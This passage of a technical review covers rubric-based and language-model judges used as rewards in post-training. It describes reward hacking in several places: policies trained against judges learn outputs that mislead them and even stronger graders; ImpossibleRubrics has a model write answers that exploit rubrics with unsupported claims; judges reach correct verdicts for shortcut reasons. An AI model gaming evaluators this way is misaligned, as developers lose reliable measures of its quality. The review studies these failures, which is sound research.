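Here θ_r and θ_j are the parameters of the generator π_r and the judge π_j. The objective is the probability that the judge's sampled judgment, given a sampled rubric, picks the labeled winner, so the rubrics themselves don't need labels. Suppose card A is labeled better than card C. A rubric that requires something personal probably leads the judge to pick A, for a reward of 1, while one that requires elegant verse probably leads it to pick C, for a reward of 0.

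If the rubric generator and the judge were trained at the same time, the same rubric could receive a reward of 1 before the judge was updated and 0 afterward. Xu and colleagues therefore alternate between training the two. They store one rubric for each pair and update the judge with GRPO, adding a reward for addressing every criterion in the required format. Then they freeze the judge and update the generator. They repeat this cycle three times, using new pairs each time.

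They train the judge first because its training signal is less noisy. Let p(r) be the probability that the judge picks the right answer with rubric r, and let u_j and u_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct verdict and of the rubric. The variances of the two gradient estimates are

$$V_{\text{judge}} = p(r)\,(1 - p(r))\,\|u_j\|^2, \qquad V_{\text{generator}} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(r)\,(1 - p(r))\,\|u_r\|^2\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(p(r)\,u_r\big)$$

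The judge's variance formula is for a fixed rubric, while the generator's has an extra term because different rubrics succeed at different rates and move the update in different directions. Under an assumption about the relative sizes of the gradients, Xu and colleagues prove that the generator's variance is larger than the judge's average variance. This supports giving the generator a stable judge, but it doesn't show that alternating works better than training both at once, and the published experiments don't test that.

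In the experiments, training the judge first gave an average of 74.8 across ten benchmark scores, and training the generator first gave 72.4. About 70% of that difference comes from one test of precise instruction following, where the score was 41.9 with the judge first and 24.4 with the generator first. Four of the other nine scores were slightly higher with the generator first.

### What Rubric-ARM achieved

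Rubric-RM, which has the same two parts but learned only by imitation, averaged 70.1 on the ten tests. The better 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model averaged 61.7, and the best 32-billion-parameter one averaged 74.0. Rubric-ARM was also faster than the small RM-R1 models and less sensitive to the order of the answers. In one example, a user asked whether a thumb war is violent. Another judge chose an answer about armed conflict, while the first requirement in Rubric-ARM's rubric was that the answer address thumb wars.

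Five of the ten tests measure whether answers follow stated instructions, which is the easiest kind of quality to write as a list of criteria. On HelpSteer3, which tests human preferences, Rubric-ARM scored 69.8, five points below a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model.

Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% on WritingPreferenceBench, the highest in Xu and colleagues' comparison, but this is less impressive than it looks because they included none of the stronger scalar models. One of these, RM-Mistral-7B, had scored 62.6% on the English pairs in the benchmark's original study.

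The same table includes the first independent check of RM-R1's 81.8% on those pairs. Xu and colleagues tested the same 7-billion-parameter version and got 59.8%. They seem to have used the same pairs, because their scores for two Skywork models match the original English results exactly. The 22-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, so either the two teams ran RM-R1 differently or one result contains a mistake. If 59.8% is right, the strongest evidence for generative models on that benchmark no longer holds.

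A policy trained with DPO on Rubric-ARM's preference labels averaged 53.4 across Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, compared with 51.3 for Rubric-RM. On a creative writing benchmark, the policy scored 39.3, only half a point above *Rubrics as Rewards*.

### Checking each criterion for one answer

Like other pairwise models, Rubric-ARM is hard to use with GRPO, which needs a reward for each answer. Xu and colleagues compare each sampled answer with the policy's most likely answer, in both orders, so the reward can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A pointwise judge can score each answer in the group separately using the same rubric.

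Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, trained such a judge. It marks each criterion true or false for one answer, and the score is the weighted average

$$s(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and a_k is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. To reduce ties, Rubric-ARROW replaces a_k with the probability of the token "true" minus the probability of "false". The table applies both versions to the three cards, with invented weights and probabilities of "true". The probability of "false" is the remainder.

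| Criterion | Weight | A (warm) | B (funny) | C (generic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to this colleague in particular | 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Has a warm tone | 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Has four lines | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score from true/false marks | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Score from probabilities | | 0.87 | 0.68 | −0.03 |

For A, the second score is (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 1.0) / 6 = 0.87. The probabilities separate A and B, which were tied on the true/false marks. But here too, a probability of 0.60 measures the judge's confidence, not how warm B is.

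The evidence that these probabilities break ties well is mixed. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, they broke 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 for random numbers. On IFBench, they broke 68 of 115 correctly, compared with 67 for random numbers. The random numbers also overturned many correct verdicts, which the judge's probabilities rarely did.

The judge's reward works like IRPM's. The generator receives a reward when the frozen judge, using the generator's rubric, scores the preferred answer higher. Long or repetitive rubrics reduce this reward.

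Rubric-ARROW averaged 73.1 on the ten tests used for Rubric-ARM. Jiang and colleagues report this as the best result among comparable open models, but their table omits Rubric-ARM's 74.8. Scoring answers separately therefore lowered accuracy on pairs by 1.7 points.

That small loss didn't clearly make Rubric-ARROW worse for training. After GRPO from the same starting policy, Rubric-ARROW's policy won 50.9% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and Rubric-ARM's won 56.2%. Correcting for length reversed the order, with Rubric-ARROW's policy at 49.3% and Rubric-ARM's at 44.8%. Rubric-ARROW's DPO policy also scored slightly higher on the creative writing benchmark, at 40.5.

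### Comparing two answers criterion by criterion

*Open Rubric System* argues that pointwise averages limit how well a judge can tell good answers apart. Once a policy writes competent cards, most meet every criterion and their scores bunch together. The judge must also apply the same standard in every separate call, or differences in strictness will look like differences in quality.

The system therefore compares two answers directly, using an ordinary language model with no special training as a judge. A guideline called a meta-rubric tells the model how to write criteria and which failures matter most. The model first lists the differences between the answers, then writes weighted criteria that fit those differences. For each criterion it gives a verdict v_k from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). A program outside the model combines the verdicts:

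$$s(A, B) = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the system kept the three criteria in the table. Cards A and B are equally personal and have the same number of lines, but A is slightly warmer. The verdicts 0, 1 and 0 give A a lead of 2/6, or 0.33, although both cards meet every criterion. In practice the system would probably replace the line count with a criterion on which the cards differ.

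With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the judge, this method averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 86.1% for a pointwise version. Accuracy on human preferences in Chinese fell from 82.3% to 75.5% when the model wrote its criteria from the query alone. Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW also write their criteria from the query alone, but their generators are trained to do it.

Whether the system outperforms a scalar model depends on the task. With the untrained Qwen3-8B as its judge, it averaged 82.6%, compared with 77.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model of the same size. But the scalar model did better on the human preferences, 76.4% to 73.5%. Its lower average came from RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test correctness and resistance to misleading style.

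The researchers also used the system to train a policy. Its average score on five benchmarks was 69.4 with the pointwise version and 71.3 with the pairwise version, compared with 68.4 for a policy trained with a scalar model. Most of the pairwise gain came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the policy trained with the scalar model scored slightly higher. These results are weak evidence about the quality of the policy's own writing.

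### Changing the criteria during training

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines pairwise comparisons with a list of criteria that grows during training. The judge is a frozen copy of the untrained policy, so the method needs neither human labels nor a stronger model. It relies on the idea that recognizing the better of two stories is easier than writing it.

For each query, the policy writes eight stories, and the judge compares every pair on each active criterion. A story's reward for a criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Every 100 steps, the program adds a criterion. The new criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones split the other half equally. With four active criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each.

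Motwani and colleagues compared this with a version of *Rubrics as Rewards* in which the judge graded each story against the whole rubric. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained with the new method kept improving past 1,000 steps. Its win rate against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-5.2, reached about 75% by step 1,300. The baseline leveled off at 55% to 65% within a few hundred steps.

Other baselines show how much each change contributed:

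| Win rate against the untrained model (%) | Full rubric from the start | Criteria added in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Each story graded separately | 57.5 | 55.7 |
| Stories compared in pairs | 69.6 | 73.9 |

Pairwise comparison accounts for most of the gain. Adding criteria in stages made little difference to the final win rate, and the four points in the bottom row could be noise, since each evaluation used only 20 prompts and 40 pairs of stories. Two other orders of the criteria gave 79.6% and 81.0%, so the result didn't depend on using the original order.

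The better evidence for adding criteria in stages is that the policy kept 93% of its initial entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are. The graded baseline kept 73%, and its stories became more repetitive.

Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons. This supports the claim that the stories improved, but the annotators didn't compare the method with the baselines. On HealthBench, the full method improved scores by 14.6%, and the version that graded answers separately improved them by 13.4%. Pairwise comparison helped less there, probably because many of the medical criteria can be checked one answer at a time.

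### What a list of criteria leaves out

The main objection to rubrics is that a list of criteria may omit what makes a piece of writing good, and training will then reward whatever the list includes. For example, a card can meet the criteria of being personal, warm and four lines long and still be dull. Motwani and colleagues saw this problem when they trained policies on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. Over 200 steps, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion every 100 steps limits this decline, but the list may still omit important qualities that nobody thought to include.

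The other part of the objection is that a weighted sum is still a scalar. This is true of Rubric-ARROW, so it can't represent cyclic preferences.

Comparisons made criterion by criterion can represent a cycle. Suppose three criteria take the place of the three colleagues. Warmth ranks the cards A, B, C, humor ranks them B, C, A, and polish ranks them C, A, B. With equal weights and verdicts of 1 or −1, A beats B by 1/3, B beats C by 1/3 and C beats A by 1/3. But turning the judge's verdicts into shares of wins, as in Rubric Curriculum RL, again leaves all three cards tied.

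*ImpossibleRubrics* tests how easily an answer can satisfy a generated rubric while failing the task. Each of its 169 tasks supplies documents and asks for a conclusion they don't support. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. One criterion in a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of evidence meant a lack of effect. An answer written to exploit that rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

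For each task, a language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. A smaller Claude model scores this answer and a prepared honest one. The rubric counts as exploited if the first answer scores at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5, in a final check, finds that the first answer makes unsupported claims.

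On 150 tasks, the share of rubrics that were exploited ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On a harder set of 45 tasks it ranged from 36% to 98%, but Qin and colleagues had chosen those tasks because at least two of three reference models had failed on them. Rubrics that matched the prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims were never exploited on the hard set, so sound rubrics were possible for these tasks. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the rate for Opus 5 from 36% to 22%.

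The rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. On the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-Flash. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that rubrics have such gaps than of how common the gaps are. It also concerns factual support, and an omission in a rubric for poems would be harder to detect because nobody could list everything a poem should and shouldn't do.

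### Better rubrics and more careful scoring

One reply to the objection is to improve the rubric before using it. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that a carelessly written rubric can be worse than none. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used criteria written from the query alone.

Their method shows the rubric writer eight sample answers. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the writer splits it into narrower ones. "Has a warm tone" might become "thanks the colleague for something" and "wishes her well in a way that fits her plans". The method discards criteria that repeat others or that favor a weak model's answers over a strong model's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. By then, the average rubric on JudgeBench has grown from about 7 criteria to 20.

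Shen and colleagues also reduce the weight of criteria that tend to agree. If Σ is the matrix of correlations between the criteria's scores, the weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where **1** is a list of ones. Suppose two criteria about warmth have a correlation of 0.9 and a third, about humor, is independent of both. The warmth criteria each get a weight of 1/√1.9, or about 0.73, and humor gets 1. Warmth then counts for 1.45 in total instead of 2.

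With refined rubrics, GPT-4o reached 73.3% on JudgeBench. The rubrics also raised its accuracy from 67.1% to 73.7% on the Chatbot Arena votes that had been difficult for J1, so the benefit extends beyond questions with right answers. Shen and colleagues also report that a policy's reward rose by up to 160% in training, compared with 10% to 20% for older rubric methods. That comparison is weak evidence about quality, because each method's progress was measured with its own reward.

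Splitting criteria finds some qualities that a first draft missed. But the filter treats the stronger model's answers as better, which is doubtful in matters of taste. If the stronger model writes polished, generic cards and the weaker one writes plain, personal ones, the filter would throw out the criterion that distinguishes A from C.

Another reply is to apply the criteria more reliably. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the scoring between programs and a judge. When a criterion has a checkable value, a language model extracts the value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the extracted value with the correct one. A judge scores only the remaining criteria. For the card, a program would count the lines and the judge would assess the tone.

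They also stop minor strengths from making up for a serious failure, which a plain weighted sum allows. Each criterion is either essential or additional. The reward is still one number per answer, but it is zero if the answer fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. C would get zero if the rubric treated a personal detail as essential, however polished its verse.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on questions about images, including charts, documents and maths. It raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewards based only on the final answer. They didn't test it on writing, where a strict rule could penalise good work. A card with five lines might be the best of the group but would score zero if the line count was marked as essential in the rubric.

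## An experiment on training against reasoning judges

A refined rubric or a stricter scoring rule can make a judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training keeps writing new answers and drifts toward whatever the judge overrates. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason in writing are less vulnerable to this drift than judges that give only a score.

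### One strong judge and its imitators

The design follows Gao and colleagues' study of over-optimization, with a language model in place of the gold reward model. The strong judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9, which the experiment treated as ground truth. This makes the comparison between judges fair, but a policy succeeds if gpt-oss-120b gives its answers high scores, whether or not a person would like them.

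The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 answers that the strong judge had scored. Some learned to output the score immediately. The others first learned to imitate the strong judge's written reasoning as well as its score, and GRPO then gave them the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where s is the strong judge's score and ŝ the smaller judge's. A score that is off by one point earns 0.99, and a 0 for an answer that the strong judge gave a 9 earns nothing. This second step mostly taught the judges to finish in the right format.

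Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Liu and colleagues tracked the policies on 1,000 new prompts, using both the judge from training and the strong judge to detect reward hacking.

### Judges with and without written reasoning

Most policies eventually received almost the maximum score from the judge that trained them. The strong judge's scores for the policies were very different depending on which of the two kinds of judge had trained them.

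Every judge that gave only a score led to severe reward hacking. Larger judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Penalizing drift from the original policy didn't help at any of the four strengths tested, and neither did giving the judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the strong judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters only reduced the reward hacking.

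| Smaller judge | Agreement with the strong judge | Policies, as scored by the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |
| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
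| 8B, imitated reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, below high effort |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than medium effort |

The agreement figures use Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They predicted training results poorly. The 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only a score agreed with the strong judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but policies trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge received far lower scores from the strong judge. Benchmarks of fixed answers measure the same kind of agreement, so they could easily miss a difference this large.

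### The two conditions

The reasoning judges succeeded, by the strong judge's standard, only under two conditions. One was access to the strong judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation step and trained the judges by GRPO alone, the judges still reasoned in writing, but the policies hacked the reward much as they had with judges that gave only a score. Skipping imitation lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement by less than one point.

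The other condition was that the judge had to reason enough before scoring. The researchers set gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high reasoning effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on its reasoning at each level. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, respectively, before scoring. On average, only training against the high-effort judge produced policies that the strong judge rated very highly.

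The policies' answers show that some of the highly rated policies had learned to mislead judges, including judges much stronger than the policy, rather than to give good answers. Their high scores are therefore not strong evidence for reasoning judges.

Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed supervision of the reasoning may be critical for a judge. A less encouraging possibility is that a judge trained to imitate another judge's reasoning closely may also pick up its blind spots. A policy that learns to exploit the imitator could then get higher scores from the original judge too. Judges trained without imitation would have different blind spots, so the original judge could detect when policies exploited them. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because gpt-oss-120b was both the teacher and the final grader.

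Shared blind spots could also explain why Raychev and colleagues found no such advantage for reasoning judges, since their final grader didn't supply the reasoning that the smaller judges imitated.

### Why a second judge's approval is weak evidence

Developers often check a trained policy with a judge that played no part in its training. Liu and colleagues did this with Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs. The benchmark's judge, prompts and scoring format all differ from those used in training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on hard prompts, which are mostly technical.

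Training against a pairwise reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters took about six times as long and had a larger effect. The Llama policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The policy had learned outputs that also misled GPT-4.1, so its leaderboard scores don't show that a small model from 2024 had caught up with o3.

A second judge is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose half of a policy's retirement cards are good, and the second judge approves 95% of the good ones. If it approves only 10% of the bad ones, its approval raises the chance that a card is good from 50% to 90%. But training has selected for bad cards that the first judge approves. If the second judge also approves 80% of them, its approval raises the chance to only 54%.

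It is unclear how often mistakes carry over from one judge to another. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so they may share more weaknesses than two judges from different companies. The two Qwen policies in the experiment did worse on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy, so success with one judge didn't always transfer.

Using judges from several companies doesn't guarantee independence either. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026) compared two ways of prompting a model to analyze collections of documents. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, which come from three developers, all favored the more structured method, while four experts who didn't know which method had produced which analysis were split. The judges shared this preference even though nobody had trained a policy against them.

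### Judges that prefer AI writing

Judges from different companies seem to share a bias toward AI-written text. FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, described it in a research post in September 2026 and in a full report a month later. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from a well-written computer science paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. A judge then compared the replacement with the original in both orders.

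The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as both writers and judges. The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination. When they scored each section against a rubric generated for that paper, the AI-written section won every time.

These rubrics were mostly long lists of the claims, methods and results that a section should cover. A model could satisfy them by summarizing the whole paper in every section, while the human author lost points for deliberately leaving things out.

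Li and colleagues count the judges' preference as a mistake because they assume the published sections are better. This is reasonable for carefully chosen papers, but they didn't have people compare the originals with the replacements blind. In an informal blind test described in the LessWrong post *on slop 1*, the post's author preferred the human text to a model's rewrite in 90% of cases, while the model used as a judge preferred the human text in 5%. One person's taste isn't much evidence, though the gap is very wide.

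### Meta's repair and its 38 human judgments

Meta's proposed repair uses existing expert writing to correct the rubrics. It starts with a general instruction telling a model how to write a rubric for a given section. A judge uses the rubrics to score the expert's section and a model's replacement, and the gap between the scores measures how well the instruction works. Another model reads the failures and revises the instruction to widen the gap. GRPO then trains the policy with the new rubrics, and the process repeats with the improved policy.

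In a pilot with 52 sections, the initial rubrics scored the model's text 4.2 points higher than the experts' on papers held out from the optimization. The revised rubrics, which rewarded concise writing and a clear focus on the section's purpose, scored the experts' text 2.76 points higher.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) used expert writing in a similar way a year earlier, training reward models on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs paired with expert-edited versions and treating the edited version as the better one.

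Meta's method could produce a rubric that widens the gap by detecting signs of AI authorship instead of poor writing. The researchers told the optimizer to avoid superficial signs, and one result suggests that it partly succeeded. The experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for papers rated as well written but only 0.37 for those rated as poorly written. If the rubric detected only AI authorship, the lead should be similar for both groups.

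The policy, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, still learned to exploit individual rubrics. After one round of training, it scored above the human authors on the rubrics it had trained with, but its score on the next set of rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0, on a scale where the human text scores 10. Li and colleagues therefore trained on two sets and reported each model's lowest score on three. By this measure, the policy improved from 8.1 to 9.6, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.4. However, the rubrics are far from a settled standard of good writing, since eight of the ten models scored above the human authors on the second set.

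The score for continuing stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but the score for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, well below GPT-5.6's 8.9. The researchers think the Wikipedia score stayed low partly because the training judge was too weak to apply the rubrics well.

Training also made the sentences in the stories longer, which the rubrics had not captured. The trained policy averaged 27 words per sentence, compared with 13 for the untrained policy and 17 for human authors. When the researchers added a program-computed reward for matching human text on sentence length and similar counts, the average fell to 20 and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

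In the human check, the researchers made 38 blind comparisons between the trained and untrained policies' writing. They preferred the trained policy 16 times to 2 on sections written for their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. Results this lopsided would hardly ever occur by chance, but all the readers had worked on the method and may have recognized what it was meant to fix. They also compared the policy only with its untrained version, so the check doesn't show that it writes as well as an expert or a stronger model. The evidence supports only the claim that the method improved one model's paper sections and stories. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the Meta researcher Jason Weston made a much larger claim when he announced the work: "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)".

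### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Developers can check a judge's written reason against the answer. If a judge overrates card C and writes that the card mentions the colleague's garden, they can read the card and see that it doesn't. This only helps if the stated reasons influenced the verdict.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges give the same reasons as people. They took human explanations of preferences and used GPT-5 to split each one into separate points. A judge lists five reasons for its own choice, and another model matches them to the human points, using each reason at most once. The measure, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge found:

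$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

Here |H_k| is the number of human points in example k, and S_k is the total score of the best matching.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. One answer left out the name and exceeded the limit, and OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the other answer. o3 identified both faults and matched three of the four points that humans made, while o3-mini matched none. o3-mini praised the chosen answer's emoji and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters, without checking their length.

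Of the 19 models, the best found only about 40% of the points made by human annotators. o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Some of the models' unmatched reasons may still be good ones that the annotators didn't mention.

Training a judge only to pick the right answer made its reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two Qwen judges. They rewarded one only for picking the right answer, and for the other they multiplied that reward by a second one for giving reasons that matched human ones. Both became about equally good at picking the right answer on the training data. With the verdict-only reward, rationale consistency (how well the judge's reasons matched human ones) fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the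 combined reward, consistency rose to 37% and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The benefit was smaller on creative writing, where consistency fell from 24% to 17% with the verdict-only reward and rose only to 25% with the combined reward.

*R-Align* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a judge earns a reward only if its verdict is correct and a second model accepts its reasoning. But the second model may also miss certain kinds of errors.

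A policy trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. The gain may be real, but a language model did the scoring, and a misleading Llama policy had ranked close to o3 on the same benchmark. Scores from human readers would be better evidence.

Wang, Liu and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to protect its own goals. The judges seem simply to have learned shortcuts, and nothing in the results points to deceptive alignment in the usual sense.

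A judge that gives the same reasons as people may not have based its verdict on them. It could list a card's personal details and still choose the card for its polish. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. A more direct test is to change the answer being judged. If a judge says it chose card A because the card mentions the garden, removing only that mention should lower A's score. If the score stays the same, the stated reason had little to do with the choice.

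Reward hacking can also be harder to notice with a reasoning judge than with a scalar model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's falling scores were a warning, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment with reasoning judges, both judges' scores rose together. The problem was visible only in the policies' answers. Because a misled judge can write a fluent justification for a high score, developers have to read the answers along with the judgments. A full training run in Liu and colleagues' experiment involved more than a million judgments, so people could read only a small sample. A sample from the early steps could easily have missed the problem, since the scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps.
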